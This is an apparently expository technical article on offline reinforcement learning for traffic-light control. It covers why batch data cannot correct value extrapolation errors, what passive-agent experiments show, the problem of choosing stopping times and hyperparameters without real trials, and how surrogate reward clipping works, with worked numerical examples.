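Experiments with neural networks matched the theory. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained on 100 contexts and redrew the recorded actions 20 times, keeping the contexts and rewards the same. The policy-based method learned very different policies from one draw to the next, but the value-based method did not. In an image-labelling task where each label was an action, adding 0.1 to every reward made the policy-based objective unstable and its results worse. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change which label is best.

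The advantage of value-based methods depends on the recorded data covering every action. Their loss is at most 2/√τ times the root-mean-square error of the values on the recorded distribution, where τ is the smallest probability the behaviour policy gives any action. The factor is 20 if τ is 0.01, and there is no limit if the behaviour policy never takes one of the actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold in that case, or for continuous actions such as phase durations. Wu and colleagues' actor follows the critic's estimates and does not reweight recorded rewards, so action instability probably doesn't explain the decline they saw.

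### What the label gets right

"Reward overfitting" is an accurate name if the recorded rewards are few and noisy, as in the earlier example of a long green recorded only on quiet evenings. Experiments by Fu, Li and their colleagues make it likely that this kind of error contributes to some declines.

If the recorded rewards are correct, the name "reward overfitting" is misleading, because the error is in the value function. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise trace the problem to the estimated values of actions that the data represent poorly. There may be no data on the agent's preferred action, in which case the agent cannot have fitted such data too closely.

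The way the agent chooses actions still resembles overfitting. Training searches for the action with the highest estimate, and a longer search can find larger errors, whether they come from noise or from extrapolation. The term "overfitting" therefore describes what happens to the policy fairly well, but it can suggest the wrong remedy. An engineer who takes it literally might record another month of the same timetable, which would only reduce the noise in the estimates for the durations already recorded.

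## Why the batch cannot correct the error or show when to stop

An agent that controls real traffic lights discovers a bad estimate by acting on it. Suppose again that every phase duration at a junction has a correct value of −200 at γ = 0.9, but the network's estimate for an untried one is −100. The agent chooses that duration, receives the usual reward of −20, and waiting times do not improve. This transition is added to the agent's data, and training on it gives a target of −110, then −119, then about −127. After 22 full updates, the estimate is within 10 of the correct value. One trial is enough here because the agent can replay the transition repeatedly.

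This loop corrects overestimates because the agent collects data on the actions it overrates. An agent that always picks the highest estimate never tries an underrated action, so correcting underestimates requires some exploration, such as an occasional random choice. Neither correction takes place in a batch, because replaying the recorded durations cannot supply the missing −20.

### Two environments with the same record

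If the behaviour policy never tried an action, no algorithm can learn that action's reward from the batch alone. Two environments are enough to prove this. In both, the agent makes a single choice between a known action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and an action that the behaviour policy never took. The untried action gives a reward of 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B. Both environments produce the same batch, because it contains only the known action and its reward of 0.5.

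Accounting for any randomness in training, an algorithm that receives this record has the same probability q of choosing the unseen action in both environments. In A it loses 0.5 when it chooses the known action, so its expected loss is 0.5(1 − q). In B it loses 0.5 when it chooses the unseen action, so its expected loss is 0.5q. These expected losses add up to 0.5 for any q, so at least one of them must be 0.25 or more.

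Ten million more records would not help, because they would all contain the same action and the same reward. One trial of the unseen action would show which action is better. If the choice comes up in every cycle and γ = 0.9, an agent that begins with a trial loses at most 0.5 in total, while a policy that cannot learn after training loses at least 2.5 in one of the two environments.

Pessimism values the unseen action at a low plausible estimate, so it sets q to 0. The agent then loses nothing in B and 0.5 in A. This is sensible if a bad green time could block a junction, but it doesn't reveal which environment the agent is in. Outside knowledge can reveal that. For example, an engineer may know that a three-second green is too short for a lorry to get across. If the reward comes from a model fitted to human comparisons, new human labels can also fill some gaps.

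Theorists measure how much evidence is missing with a coverage coefficient. For each state-action pair, they divide how often a policy would produce it by how often it appears in the data, and take the largest ratio. If a policy always uses an extended green that the behaviour policy used in one cycle in a hundred, the ratio in that state is about 100. If the behaviour policy never used it, the ratio is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) concludes that consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the ratio is infinite. A theorem in *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) includes a constant loss if the behaviour policy does not fully support any optimal policy.

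*A Tutorial* (2025) states that algorithms cannot infer the optimal policy without data on the trajectory that leads to high rewards. But the parts of that trajectory can come from different runs. If one recorded run clears the main road well, and another starts from the resulting traffic and clears the side street well, Q-learning can combine them into a policy that does better than either run.

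Even when the batch leads to the right policy, the agent may be unable to verify it. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a set of slot machines in which the first has a mean payout of 1 and all the others 1 − 3ε, where ε is the loss the designer will tolerate. The batch contains many plays of the first machine and none of the others. A pessimistic agent picks the first machine, which is correct. But an algorithm that has to guarantee, with probability 1 − δ, that its choice is within ε of the best must play every other machine on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² times. They call the first kind of learning unverifiable and the second verifiable, and note that most guarantees for pessimistic methods are of the unverifiable kind. A policy can be verified from the batch alone only if the data also cover the alternatives,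 although clearly bad ones need less coverage than close competitors.

They also show how a few trials can fill the gaps in a record. In their example, the agent moves from a starting state to one of two others, each with three actions. In one state the actions are hard to tell apart, but the record has enough data to do so. In the other they are easy to tell apart, but the record covers only one of them. Without new trials, any algorithm must lose on the order of √ε, where ε is the tolerance, in at least one of two environments that fit the record. An algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² trials without the record, and at most on the order of 1/ε^1.6 with it. For ε = 0.01, leaving out constant factors, the loss without trials is 0.1, ten times the tolerance, and using the record reduces the number of trials from 10,000 to about 1,600.

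The ambiguity can remain even if the batch covers the best policy. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) construct a problem in which the learner has only four candidate value functions, one of them correct. The first decision is between two actions with mean rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 + Δ. The action with the higher mean reward leads, through one of many intermediate states, to a state where the recorded action gives a reward of 1. The other leads to a state where the recorded action gives 0, one unrecorded action gives 1 and another gives −2.

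The optimal values of the two first actions differ by only Δ, because a perfectly informed agent would collect a reward of 1 after either one. A learner that picks the wrong first action and then keeps to the recorded action loses about 1. The batch consists of separate transitions, so the learner can link the first action to the last reward only if the same intermediate state appears in two of them. It could instead detect the difference in the first reward, but for Δ = 0.01 that takes on the order of 10,000 samples. Liu and colleagues extend the result to batches of complete trajectories. In online learning, the agent could test a candidate explanation of the environment with data from its own policy, but Liu and colleagues point out that it cannot do this offline.

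### Active and passive agents

These proofs concern worst cases that theorists designed. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) measured the effect in practice with pairs of agents that learned from the same data, though only one controlled what the data contained. The idea came from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Held and Hein, who coupled two young animals so that both received the same visual input, but only the one that directed their movement developed adequate vision.

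Both agents used Double DQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks, to play Atari video games. They started from different random weights and trained on the same data in the same order. The active agent generated this data by playing a million steps in each of 200 rounds. The passive agent played only in tests, whose results were never added to its training data. Fujimoto and colleagues' concurrent experiment had a similar design but used one simulated robot. Ostrovski and colleagues covered 57 games and repeated the experiment with other agents and simpler tasks.

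The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of the recorded states, on average over the games. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the actions the active agent usually took but less closely related for other actions. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training. The passive agent can evidently fail without such growing overestimates.

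Earlier explanations attributed much of the failure to bootstrapping, so Ostrovski and colleagues tested its effect separately. They computed the passive agent's targets from the active agent's values and choices, so both networks had the same sequence of targets. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but its performance improved only slightly, and it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it.

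The shared targets covered only the recorded actions. A network can match all of these targets and still rank a rare action too high. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network to reproduce the active network's values for every action in each state, the gap became much smaller and in some games disappeared. This training also gave the passive network value estimates for actions the active agent had not taken.

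In another experiment, they trained an agent normally, copied it and froze the original. The copy started with the same weights, and therefore the same policy, and trained on new data from the frozen agent's play. Its performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. When they instead trained the copy on a fixed set of the last million transitions from the agent's training, its performance fell more slowly. Those transitions came from many successive versions of the agent, so they probably included more of the alternatives to its preferred actions.

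The copy also collapsed when it learned only to predict the returns that the original actually received, with no bootstrapping, so Q-learning's preference for the highest estimate in its targets cannot explain the collapse. Different starting weights cannot explain it either. The copy's prediction error fell as intended, and anyone who followed only that error would have thought that training was going well. But its estimates for rare actions were poor, and it occasionally chose one of those actions because the estimate was too high.

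Several variations of the experiment support this explanation. When the active agent chose randomly more often, the passive agent's relative performance improved, because the data covered more of the alternatives. Making the game randomly repeat actions, which adds noise but no new choices, had no substantial effect. More training updates made the passive agent worse, and a larger store of past data mostly delayed its decline. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi obtained strong offline results in 2020 with the complete record of a training run, which held 200 million transitions rather than one million. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the larger dataset explains those results.

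Finally, Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive agent play and mixed its own experience into its training data. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the data was its own, and disappeared at 50 per cent. This is consistent with the idea that an agent needs to see the results of the actions it overrates. But they did not test the same amount of data from a third agent, so more varied data may explain part of the improvement. Most of the detailed tests also used only four games. From this evidence they offer the "working conjecture" that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data, though they add that strong regularisation might prevent this.

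### Agents that learn a world model

An agent can also learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward, and then train its policy on simulated runs inside the model. A world model might seem safer to learn from someone else's data, because how traffic responds to a green light doesn't depend on who chose the light. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested this on 31 tasks, including playing simple video games and making simulated robots walk or handle objects. All their agents used DreamerV3, a leading method of this kind.

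An active agent collected its own data for a million steps. A tandem agent trained on the same data in the same order, and a passive agent had the active agent's complete record from the start. Both offline agents started from different random weights. Over the whole set of tasks, they generally did worse than the active agent, although the passive agent matched or beat it on some.

In a maze where the agent had to move a ball to a target, only the active agent succeeded. Chen and colleagues took the route each final policy followed and counted the visits to each place along it in the active agent's training data. The median was 650 visits for the active agent's route, 54.5 for the passive agent's and 37 for the tandem agent's. The offline agents had left the part of the maze that their data covered well. At one point the passive agent's world model placed the ball near the target when the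 ball was in an unfamiliar part of the maze.

Policy training exploited errors in the world model. When an active agent's policy leads it to a state where the model predicts too much reward, the model learns from the reward the agent actually receives. Because an offline agent collects no new data, it continues to train on the false prediction. In seven tasks where Chen and colleagues compared value estimates with real returns, the offline agents generally gave high values to runs that earned little.

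In some tasks, such as running on four legs, the passive agent improved faster than the active agent at first. It could learn from successful runs from the start, while the active agent could produce them only later. As training continued, the passive agent's results varied more or fell, much as Wu and colleagues' traffic controllers first improved and then got worse.

Chen and colleagues also gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step, so that only the policies differed. This nearly removed the gap between the agents in a hopping task, but a large gap remained in a four-legged task. The active agent's experience had corrected the world model in the places its policy visited, but another policy could still reach places where the model was wrong.

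When the passive agent collected 10 per cent of its data itself, it matched the active agent in most tasks. With 1 per cent, its performance fluctuated, and in a few tasks it was worse than with none. Another version collected data only when it seemed necessary. Every 5,000 steps, Chen and colleagues ran the current policy for four test episodes and compared the world model's error there with its error on the recorded data. If the ratio exceeded 1.35, the agent collected 2,000 more steps. This version collected an average of 5.67 per cent of its data itself, ranging from none in two tasks to 20.31 per cent in a task with a simulated reaching arm.

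These percentages exclude the test episodes. Running four every 5,000 steps adds up to 800 over a million-step run, and few cities would permit that many on their streets. Chen and colleagues suggest testing less often and leave a purely offline check to later work.

Data that cover more situations can replace some of this contact with the environment. Passive agents did better when trained on data from an active agent that sought out situations its world model predicted poorly than on data from an agent that pursued only the task. On hard tasks, pure exploration produced too few successful runs, and a mixture of exploration and task reward worked better. A city that expects to train a controller later could therefore deliberately vary its timetable, within safe limits, while it records data.

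### Choosing a stopping time and a strength of regularisation

If performance rises and then falls during training, the designer can avoid the decline by stopping at the peak, but only if they know where it is. For example, if the training program saves the policy every 10,000 updates, early stopping means choosing one of the saved policies, and the choice depends on their real returns. Setting the strength of a regularisation term requires the same choice among policies trained at different strengths. If the term is too weak, the agent follows errors in its estimates, and if it is too strong, the agent learns little beyond the recorded behaviour.

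The two-environment proof also applies to stopping rules. Suppose an early policy takes the known action and a later one takes the unseen action. The later policy is better in A and the earlier one is better in B, but a stopping rule that uses only the batch must make the same choice in both. Holding out part of the batch doesn't help, because that part contains the same action and the same reward.

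Off-policy evaluation is the usual substitute for a real test. It estimates a policy's return from data that another policy collected. One method reweights the recorded runs. It multiplies each run's return by

π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × …

where π is the new policy, b is the behaviour policy and there is one factor for each decision. If π stays within the data support, the average of these weighted returns is an unbiased estimate. It can still be useless. Suppose the behaviour policy chose between two durations by tossing a coin, and the new policy makes a definite choice in every state. Over ten cycles, a recorded run has a weight of 1,024 if all ten choices match and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 recorded runs, there is a 38 per cent chance that none matches. The estimate is then 0, which is better than any policy could really achieve, since every reward in the traffic example is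 negative.

Another method fits a value function for the new policy by bootstrapping, but this can bring back the extrapolation errors that the evaluation was meant to detect. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) found that the best value of one of the method's settings varied between environments. Choosing that value from the data is a separate model-selection problem, because the true error of the value estimates is unavailable. One of the paper's solutions divides the recorded runs into three parts, the first to build a critic, the second to fit the value function and the third to score the candidate settings. This reduces the risk of fitting noise, but all three parts come from the same behaviour policy, so none of them covers an action that policy never took. In the two-environment example, any estimate for the policy that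 takes the unseen action is wrong by at least 0.5 in A or in B.

A third possibility is to build a simulator from the record. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) uses a model that predicts what will happen from the most similar recorded transitions. The model helps choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the designer fixes before training, for an agent that will then learn in the real environment. This purpose is more modest than choosing a final policy. The agent can still correct its mistakes, unlike a batch policy chosen with the same model.

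### Using the critic to choose a policy

Offline hyperparameter selection trains several policies with different settings and picks one without trying any of them. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) applies it to controllers that hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced. The training data came from buses running without such control. The study trained policies with a range of hyperparameters and ranked them by the critic's average value in the last round of training. One group of policies that had learned nothing useful had both low critic values and low actual returns, so the critic could help to weed out failures in that case.

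Using critic values to find the best policy is riskier, because overestimation raises the number used for the ranking. Suppose a policy trained without regularisation has a critic value of −150 and a real return of −230. Another, trained with a penalty on unfamiliar actions, has a critic value of −215 and a real return of −205. Ranking by critic value would select the first policy, even though its real return is lower. The penalty is designed to lower the critic's values, so comparing them across penalty strengths will tend to favour the weakest penalty.

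*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that Paine and colleagues addressed offline selection directly in 2020, but only for imitation of the recorded behaviour and two critic-based methods. A way of ranking that works for one family of methods may not work for another, since their critics can be wrong in different ways.

*A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2021) proposes measurements that the designer can follow during training, and conditions that indicate overfitting or underfitting, instead of estimating every policy's return. The designer then uses the diagnosis to help choose a saved policy, the strength of regularisation and the design of the network. The method is modelled on the held-out check used in ordinary prediction.

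Such measurements can guide a designer if they track real returns on the task at hand. Held-out error had only a small advantage across Li and colleagues' seven tasks, which gives some grounds for caution. In Ostrovski and colleagues' experiment with copied agents, prediction error fell while performance collapsed. A workflow that relies on these measurements needs testing on tasks where real returns are available, and a new task may still behave differently.

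### Real tests in published results

Many published offline results depend on real tests, which researchers run in simulators to choose hyperparameters. Jackson and colleagues found that earlier work often used extensive tests without documenting them. A method that scores well after hundreds of trials may be a poor choice for a hospital or city that can run only ten. Comparisons between methods are also unfair if some researchers tried more hyperparameter settings than others.

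The term "batch reinforcement learning" is often used for four different settings. In the first and strictest, the designer trains one policy offline and deploys it without any adjustment. In the second, the designer trains several policies and tests them for a limited number of episodes before deployment. In the third, the designer tests and selects policies after deployment. In the fourth, a single policy keeps learning from the new data after deployment. Many papers report results for the second setting as if they belonged to the first, without stating how many tests were run.

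Jackson and colleagues' evaluation makes the number of tests explicit. Each method must use one range of hyperparameters for all data sets, so that researchers cannot redesign it for each task. They trained 20 policies per method on each data set, with hyperparameters from this range, and recorded each policy's returns over many episodes. They then simulated the choice that a designer would face. They took eight of the 20 policies, and a selection rule repeatedly picked one to test, favouring policies with high average returns or few tests so far. Each test gave the return of one episode. After every test, they recorded the true average return of the policy that currently looked best. They repeated the simulation 500 times.

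None of the ten methods did well on all nine data sets. ReBRAC and IQL were the most competitive. ReBRAC ranked first at some number of tests on five data sets and IQL on four. The original results for three methods that learn a model of the environment covered only simulated locomotion. On the other tasks, none of these three ranked higher than sixth or beat plain imitation, whatever the number of tests. Jackson and colleagues attribute this partly to hyperparameters overfitted to locomotion.

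More tests did not always lead to a better choice. On one Hopper data set, Jackson and colleagues found a group of "distractor" policies with a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum. Suppose a good policy always returns 80, while a distractor returns 100 a quarter of the time and 50 otherwise, for an average of 62.5. After one test of each, the designer has a 25 per cent chance of picking the distractor. With three distractors, each tested once, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one looks better than the good policy. This is the slot-machine problem from the start of training, with policies in place of actions. Further tests of the same policies eventually correct the mistake.

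At a real junction, this may take a long time. If the returns of half-hour rush periods have a standard deviation of 20 and two policies differ by 5 on average, each policy must run for about 128 periods before the expected difference is twice its standard error. One trial is enough in the two-environment example only because its payments contain no noise.

*Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) takes the simpler approach of using one hyperparameter setting for each group of related tasks. It argues that choosing the best setting for every data set gives overly optimistic results, since a designer without access to the environment could not do the same. Its main settings come from earlier methods, not from its own test returns. This prevents new tuning on the test tasks, but tests run by the earlier researchers could still have influenced the inherited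 settings.

If some real trials are possible, the designer can use them to test all the candidate policies, which helps to find the best one, or to train a promising candidate further, which can improve it. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a limited budget of trials between these two uses by fitting straight-line forecasts to each policy's recent results. It reports that this works better than committing to one policy or dividing the trials equally. The trials provide information that the recorded data lack, but using them means the method is no longer strictly batch learning.

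When no trial is possible, Steier recommends estimating coverage before trying to improve the policy. If coverage is poor, the designer should report a range for the policy's likely return and wait for more data before deploying it. A designer who goes ahead anyway has to choose the regularisation strength by a rule that needs no trial. Wu and colleagues did this for surrogate reward clipping by setting its thresholds from quartiles.

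## How surrogate reward clipping works

Surrogate reward clipping (SRC) applies to tasks that have one reward for a whole system and a separate reward for each of its parts. Wu and colleagues used it on a network of five junctions, each with its own controller. The global reward, r_g, is the negative of the average waiting time across the network over one cycle. The local reward, r_i, is the same measure for junction i alone. A designer can compute average waiting time, queue length or throughput for a network of any size, including a single junction.

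The controllers cannot exchange information in operation, but MADDPG, the multi-agent actor-critic method that Wu and colleagues started from, lets them do so during training. Each actor receives only its own junction's observations, while each critic receives the observations and actions of all the junctions. SRC changes the reward that the critics learn from, without adding data or changing the design of the actors and critics.

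### Why add a local reward

The city wants a high r_g, but a controller can learn more quickly from r_i. Suppose that r_g is the average of the five local rewards, and that a new green time raises the reward at one junction by 10 without affecting the others, so r_g rises by only 2. If the local rewards also vary at random, independently of each other and each with a standard deviation of 20, then r_g has a standard deviation of 20/√5, or about 8.9. The improvement is 0.5 standard deviations in the local reward but only about 0.22 in r_g. Detecting it in r_g therefore takes five times as many cycles, which is a serious handicap for a controller that acts only once per cycle.

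OpenAI's agents for the team video game Dota 2 had a similar problem. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a "team spirit" setting that determined how much of each player's reward came from the team's results. A low value reduced the noise in the updates early in training, although the real goal was the team's success.

With local rewards, a junction can shorten its own queue by releasing cars into a street that is already full, which adds to the queue at the neighbouring junction. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022) gives traffic signal control as an example of a task where local rewards speed up learning but can lead to selfish behaviour. Wu and colleagues also state that optimising r_i at each junction will not produce optimal policies.

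### The plain mixture

An obvious compromise is to give each controller a weighted average of the two rewards:

α r_g + (1 − α) r_i

where α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. If α is too small, the controllers neglect cooperation. If it is too large, the local reward has almost no effect. Wu and colleagues add that the best value may differ from one traffic network to another.

For example, suppose a controller must choose between two plans for its junction. Plan X has a global reward of −30 and a local reward of −20, while plan Y has a global reward of −32 and a local reward of −10. If r_g is again the average over five junctions, choosing Y over X raises this junction's reward by 10 but lowers the total for the other four by 20, so X is better for the city. With α = 0.5, however, the mixture is −25 for X and −21 for Y, so the controller chooses Y.

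The mixture gives Y the higher score when 10(1 − α) is greater than 2α, which holds for any α below about 0.83. Y would lose at any α above about 0.33 if it lowered the global reward by 20 instead of 2, but only at an α above about 0.95 if it lowered it by 0.5. The right weight therefore depends on how much harm a junction can do to its neighbours, which nobody knows in advance. A designer with only a batch of data cannot run the real tests needed to choose among weights.

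Mixtures can still work well without much tuning. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (Mao, Gong and Xiao, 2020) tested them on simulated computer networks, in which routers divided data among several paths to minimise the load on the busiest link. The global reward depended on the busiest link in the whole network, and the local reward on the busiest link attached to the router. In ten runs of each reward on each of three networks, training converged in 30, 30 and 10 per cent of runs with the global reward alone, 50, 40 and 30 per cent with the local reward alone, and 60, 50 and 50 per cent with the sum of the two, which is equivalent to α = 0.5.

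The mixture's main advantage was that training converged more often. On the medium-sized network, a purely local reward that covered every link the router could send data over gave the lowest load on the busiest link, 0.62 of capacity. Ten runs are too few to establish small differences, and Mao and colleagues call their experiments preliminary.

They then gradually lowered the weight of the local reward during training, until the routers received something close to the global reward. Training converged more often than with the fixed mixtures in five of six cases, and equally often in the sixth. But the results were sensitive to how fast the weight fell and to the size of the store of past experience, and both needed careful adjustment.

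An extra reward term can also make results worse. *Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a bonus for spreading electric cars evenly over charging stations. QMIX, a method that combines several agents' values using information about the whole network, did better without the bonus. The suggested reason is that QMIX already had the load information, and the bonus pulled training towards a slightly different goal. MADDPG's critics also receive information from every junction, so another term may not help them.

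An agent can also learn from several rewards without mixing them into a single number. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020) extended MADDPG to maximise the global and local rewards simultaneously. On a simulated escort task, this gave better and more stable results than a direct adaptation of MADDPG.

### Clipping the local reward

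SRC keeps the mixture but puts a ceiling on the local part:

α r_g + (1 − α) min(r_i, c_i)

The term min(r_i, c_i) is the smaller of the local reward r_i and its cap c_i. While r_i is below the cap, an improvement in it counts in full, as in the plain mixture. Once r_i reaches the cap, further improvement adds nothing, so the controller can increase its total only by increasing r_g.

With α = 0.5 and a cap of −20, the two plans change places:

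| Plan | Global reward | Local reward | Plain mixture | Clipped mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −30 | −20 | −25 | −25 |
| Y | −32 | −10 | −21 | −26 |

The cap lowers Y's local reward from −10 to −20, the same as X's. For any α between 0 and 1, the global reward alone then determines which of the two scores higher.

Wu and colleagues consider c_i easier to set than α because it has a clear physical meaning. They set it to a statistic of each junction's recorded local rewards, such as the median or the third quartile, so the cap reflects that junction's traffic and the designer needs no trials to compute it. If eight recorded cycles at a junction have local rewards of −48, −40, −33, −27, −23, −21, −19 and −12, the median is −25 and the third quartile is −20. With a cap at the third quartile, the two best cycles, at −19 and −12, both count as −20.

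The formula still contains α, and its value can matter. Suppose the best plan for the network holds back cars at this junction to protect the next one, giving a global reward of −30 and a local reward of −28. A rival plan has a global reward of −32 and a local reward of −20. The cap of −20 changes neither local reward. With α = 0.5, the controller compares −29 with −26 and picks the rival, as it does for any α below 0.8. Clipping stops the controller from gaining by raising the local reward above the cap, but up to the cap the controller can still put this junction's waiting time ahead of the network's.

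The cap applies to each cycle separately, so a good cycle can no longer make up for a bad one. For example, two cycles with local rewards of −10 and −30 have the same total as two cycles with −20 each. Clipping lowers the −10 to −20, so the uneven pair then totals −50, while the even pair still totals −40. The local term therefore favours steady waiting times.

Clipping also reduces the error from rewards that are too high by chance. In the earlier example of a long green recorded only on two quiet evenings, the average reward was −8, while the long-run average was −30. If these are local rewards, the cap lowers the reward on both evenings to −20, which is 10 above the long-run average instead of 22. The global reward on those evenings was probably too high as well, but SRC does not change it. The cap also does not correct for unusually bad cycles, because it only lowers rewards.

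### A regularisation term with an upper bound

The critic for junction i estimates the expected discounted sum of the clipped mixture. An expected sum can be split into parts, so the value of a policy is

Q = α E[Σ γᵗ r_g] + (1 − α) E[Σ γᵗ min(r_i, c_i)]

where Σ adds up the cycles t = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to the last cycle T, and E averages over chance. If Q_g stands for the first expectation and Q_i for the second, taking α outside the brackets gives

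Q = α (Q_g + ((1 − α)/α) Q_i)

Multiplying every value by the same positive number α does not change which policy is best, so maximising the clipped mixture is the same as maximising the true global value plus a second term of weight (1 − α)/α. The weight is 1 for α = 0.5, about 0.11 for α = 0.9 and 9 for α = 0.1. Wu and colleagues regard the second term as a regulariser that keeps the policy from fitting the batch too closely.

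No cycle can contribute more than c_i to the second term, so

Q_i ≤ c_i (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ)

With c_i = −20 and γ = 0.9, the limit is about −130 for ten cycles and −200 for an endless run.

The unclipped local return already had an upper bound of 0, because waiting time can't be negative. The cap's practical effect is therefore to remove the incentive to improve a local reward that is already good. The bound itself would matter more for a reward without a natural maximum.

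The split is exact for true expected returns, but the critic is a neural network, and the formula does not keep its output within the bound.

### An unrecorded plan

Suppose the junction has a third option, plan Z, which the behaviour policy never used. Its true global reward is −60, twice as bad as X's, but the network extrapolates from other plans and estimates it at −10. Its local reward is −20, which the network estimates correctly. The estimated clipped mixture is

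0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−20) = −15

This is higher than the −25 for X and the −26 for Y, so the controller chooses Z. With the true global reward, the mixture for Z would be −40 and Z would come last. Z yields 30 less global reward than X. Clipping makes no difference because Z's local reward does not exceed the cap and the error is in the global part.

With the same mistaken global estimate, X would have ranked above Z if Z's estimated local reward had been below −40. SRC can therefore reject an overrated plan when its local reward is poor and the network predicts that reward well. But all plans with local rewards at or above the cap receive the same local contribution, so their ranking depends entirely on the estimated global value. If the cap is the median, half of the recorded cycles have local rewards at or above it.

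Clipping can help when the error is in the local estimate. For example, an unrecorded plan might have a correctly estimated global reward of −40 and a true local reward of −50, which the network estimates at −5. The plain mixture gives −22.5, and the controller prefers this plan to X. If the designer clips the local estimate at −20, the mixture gives −30 and the controller prefers X. This works for a single decision when a separate network predicts the local reward. A critic that learns one value for the whole mixture has no separate local estimate to clip. It learns from recorded rewards that SRC has already clipped, but its output for an unrecorded plan can still take any value.

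A designer could impose part of the bound directly. Since r_g is never positive, the true value of the clipped mixture over an endless run cannot exceed 0.5 × (−200) = −100 at γ = 0.9. The training program could therefore lower any target above −100 to −100. This step is not part of the SRC formula, and it would not rule out Z, because choosing Z in every cycle has an estimated value of −150, which is below the limit but well above the −250 of X.

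SRC also leaves bootstrapping unchanged. In the earlier one-state example of a runaway estimate, each update multiplied the old estimate by 1.0395. Clipping can change the reward that the update adds but not this multiplier. With a reward of −10 per step, a starting estimate above about 253 still grows without limit.

The local reward does not fill gaps in the record either, because it comes from the same cycles as the global one.

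### The cost in the true objective

Even with perfect estimates, a controller that maximises a mixture may not get the highest possible global return. A short argument limits the loss if one decision-maker controls everything and maximises the mixture exactly. Write G for a policy's true global return, L for its clipped local return and w for the weight (1 − α)/α. Let π* be the policy with the highest G, and let π′ be the policy with the highest G + wL. By definition,

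G(π′) + wL(π′) ≥ G(π*) + wL(π*)

and rearranging gives

G(π*) − G(π′) ≤ w (L(π′) − L(π*))

The left side is the loss. The difference on the right is at most the range of L, so the loss is at most (1 − α)/α times the range of the clipped local return.

The cap tightens this bound by lowering the top of the range. Suppose local rewards lie between −60 and −5 and γ = 0.9. In an endless run, the unclipped local return can vary by 55/(1 − 0.9) = 550. A cap of −20 reduces this to 400, and a cap of −25 reduces it to 350. With α = 0.5, these numbers are also the bounds on the loss. The bounds are very loose, since a reward of −30 in every cycle gives a total return of only −300.

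The inequality before the last step is more useful. With a cap of −20, L(π′) cannot exceed −200, so the loss is at most w times the amount by which the best global policy falls short of −200 in clipped local return. If that policy has a local reward of −24 in every cycle, it falls short by 40, and the loss is at most 40. Without the cap, the same calculation gives a bound of 190. If the best global policy reaches the cap in every cycle, as Plan X does in the first example, the loss is zero whatever the value of α.

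A lower cap makes this favourable case more likely but weakens the regularisation. If the cap is below every possible local reward, the local term is constant and the controller optimises the original objective again. The quartile rule sets the cap between these extremes without requiring knowledge of the best policy's local rewards, which the batch may not contain.

The same form of bound holds for other regularisers. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, consider terms that depend on the policy's action probabilities in each state, such as a bonus for randomness. They prove that the best policy for the regularised problem loses at most the range of the term divided by 1 − γ. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Finding the Near Optimal Policy via Adaptive Reduced Regularization in MDPs*, use a similar bound that is proportional to the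 weight of the term. Their algorithm solves the problem with a large weight, then repeatedly halves the weight and solves the problem again, starting from the previous solution. After ten halvings, the weight and the bound are both about a thousandth of their original values.

This resembles the falling local weight in the packet-routing experiments. Its disadvantage for a batch agent is that any protection against errors in the estimates disappears as the weight approaches zero, even though the bound on the loss with perfect estimates improves. In plan Z's case, the best global policy reached the cap, so the bound on the loss from SRC was zero, but the controller still lost 30. The real loss depends on both the bound and the extrapolation error.

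### Several controllers

The proof assumes a single decision-maker, but Wu and colleagues train one controller per junction, each with its own clipped mixture. Several agents can settle on a poor joint outcome even if they all maximise the true objective. Suppose two junctions each choose between an early and a late green light. The global reward is −20 if both choose late, −30 if both choose early and −40 if they differ. When both choose early, neither can improve the result by changing alone, so they may stay there and lose 10 per cycle. This can happen even with α = 1, where the local term has no weight and the single-agent bound on the loss would be zero.

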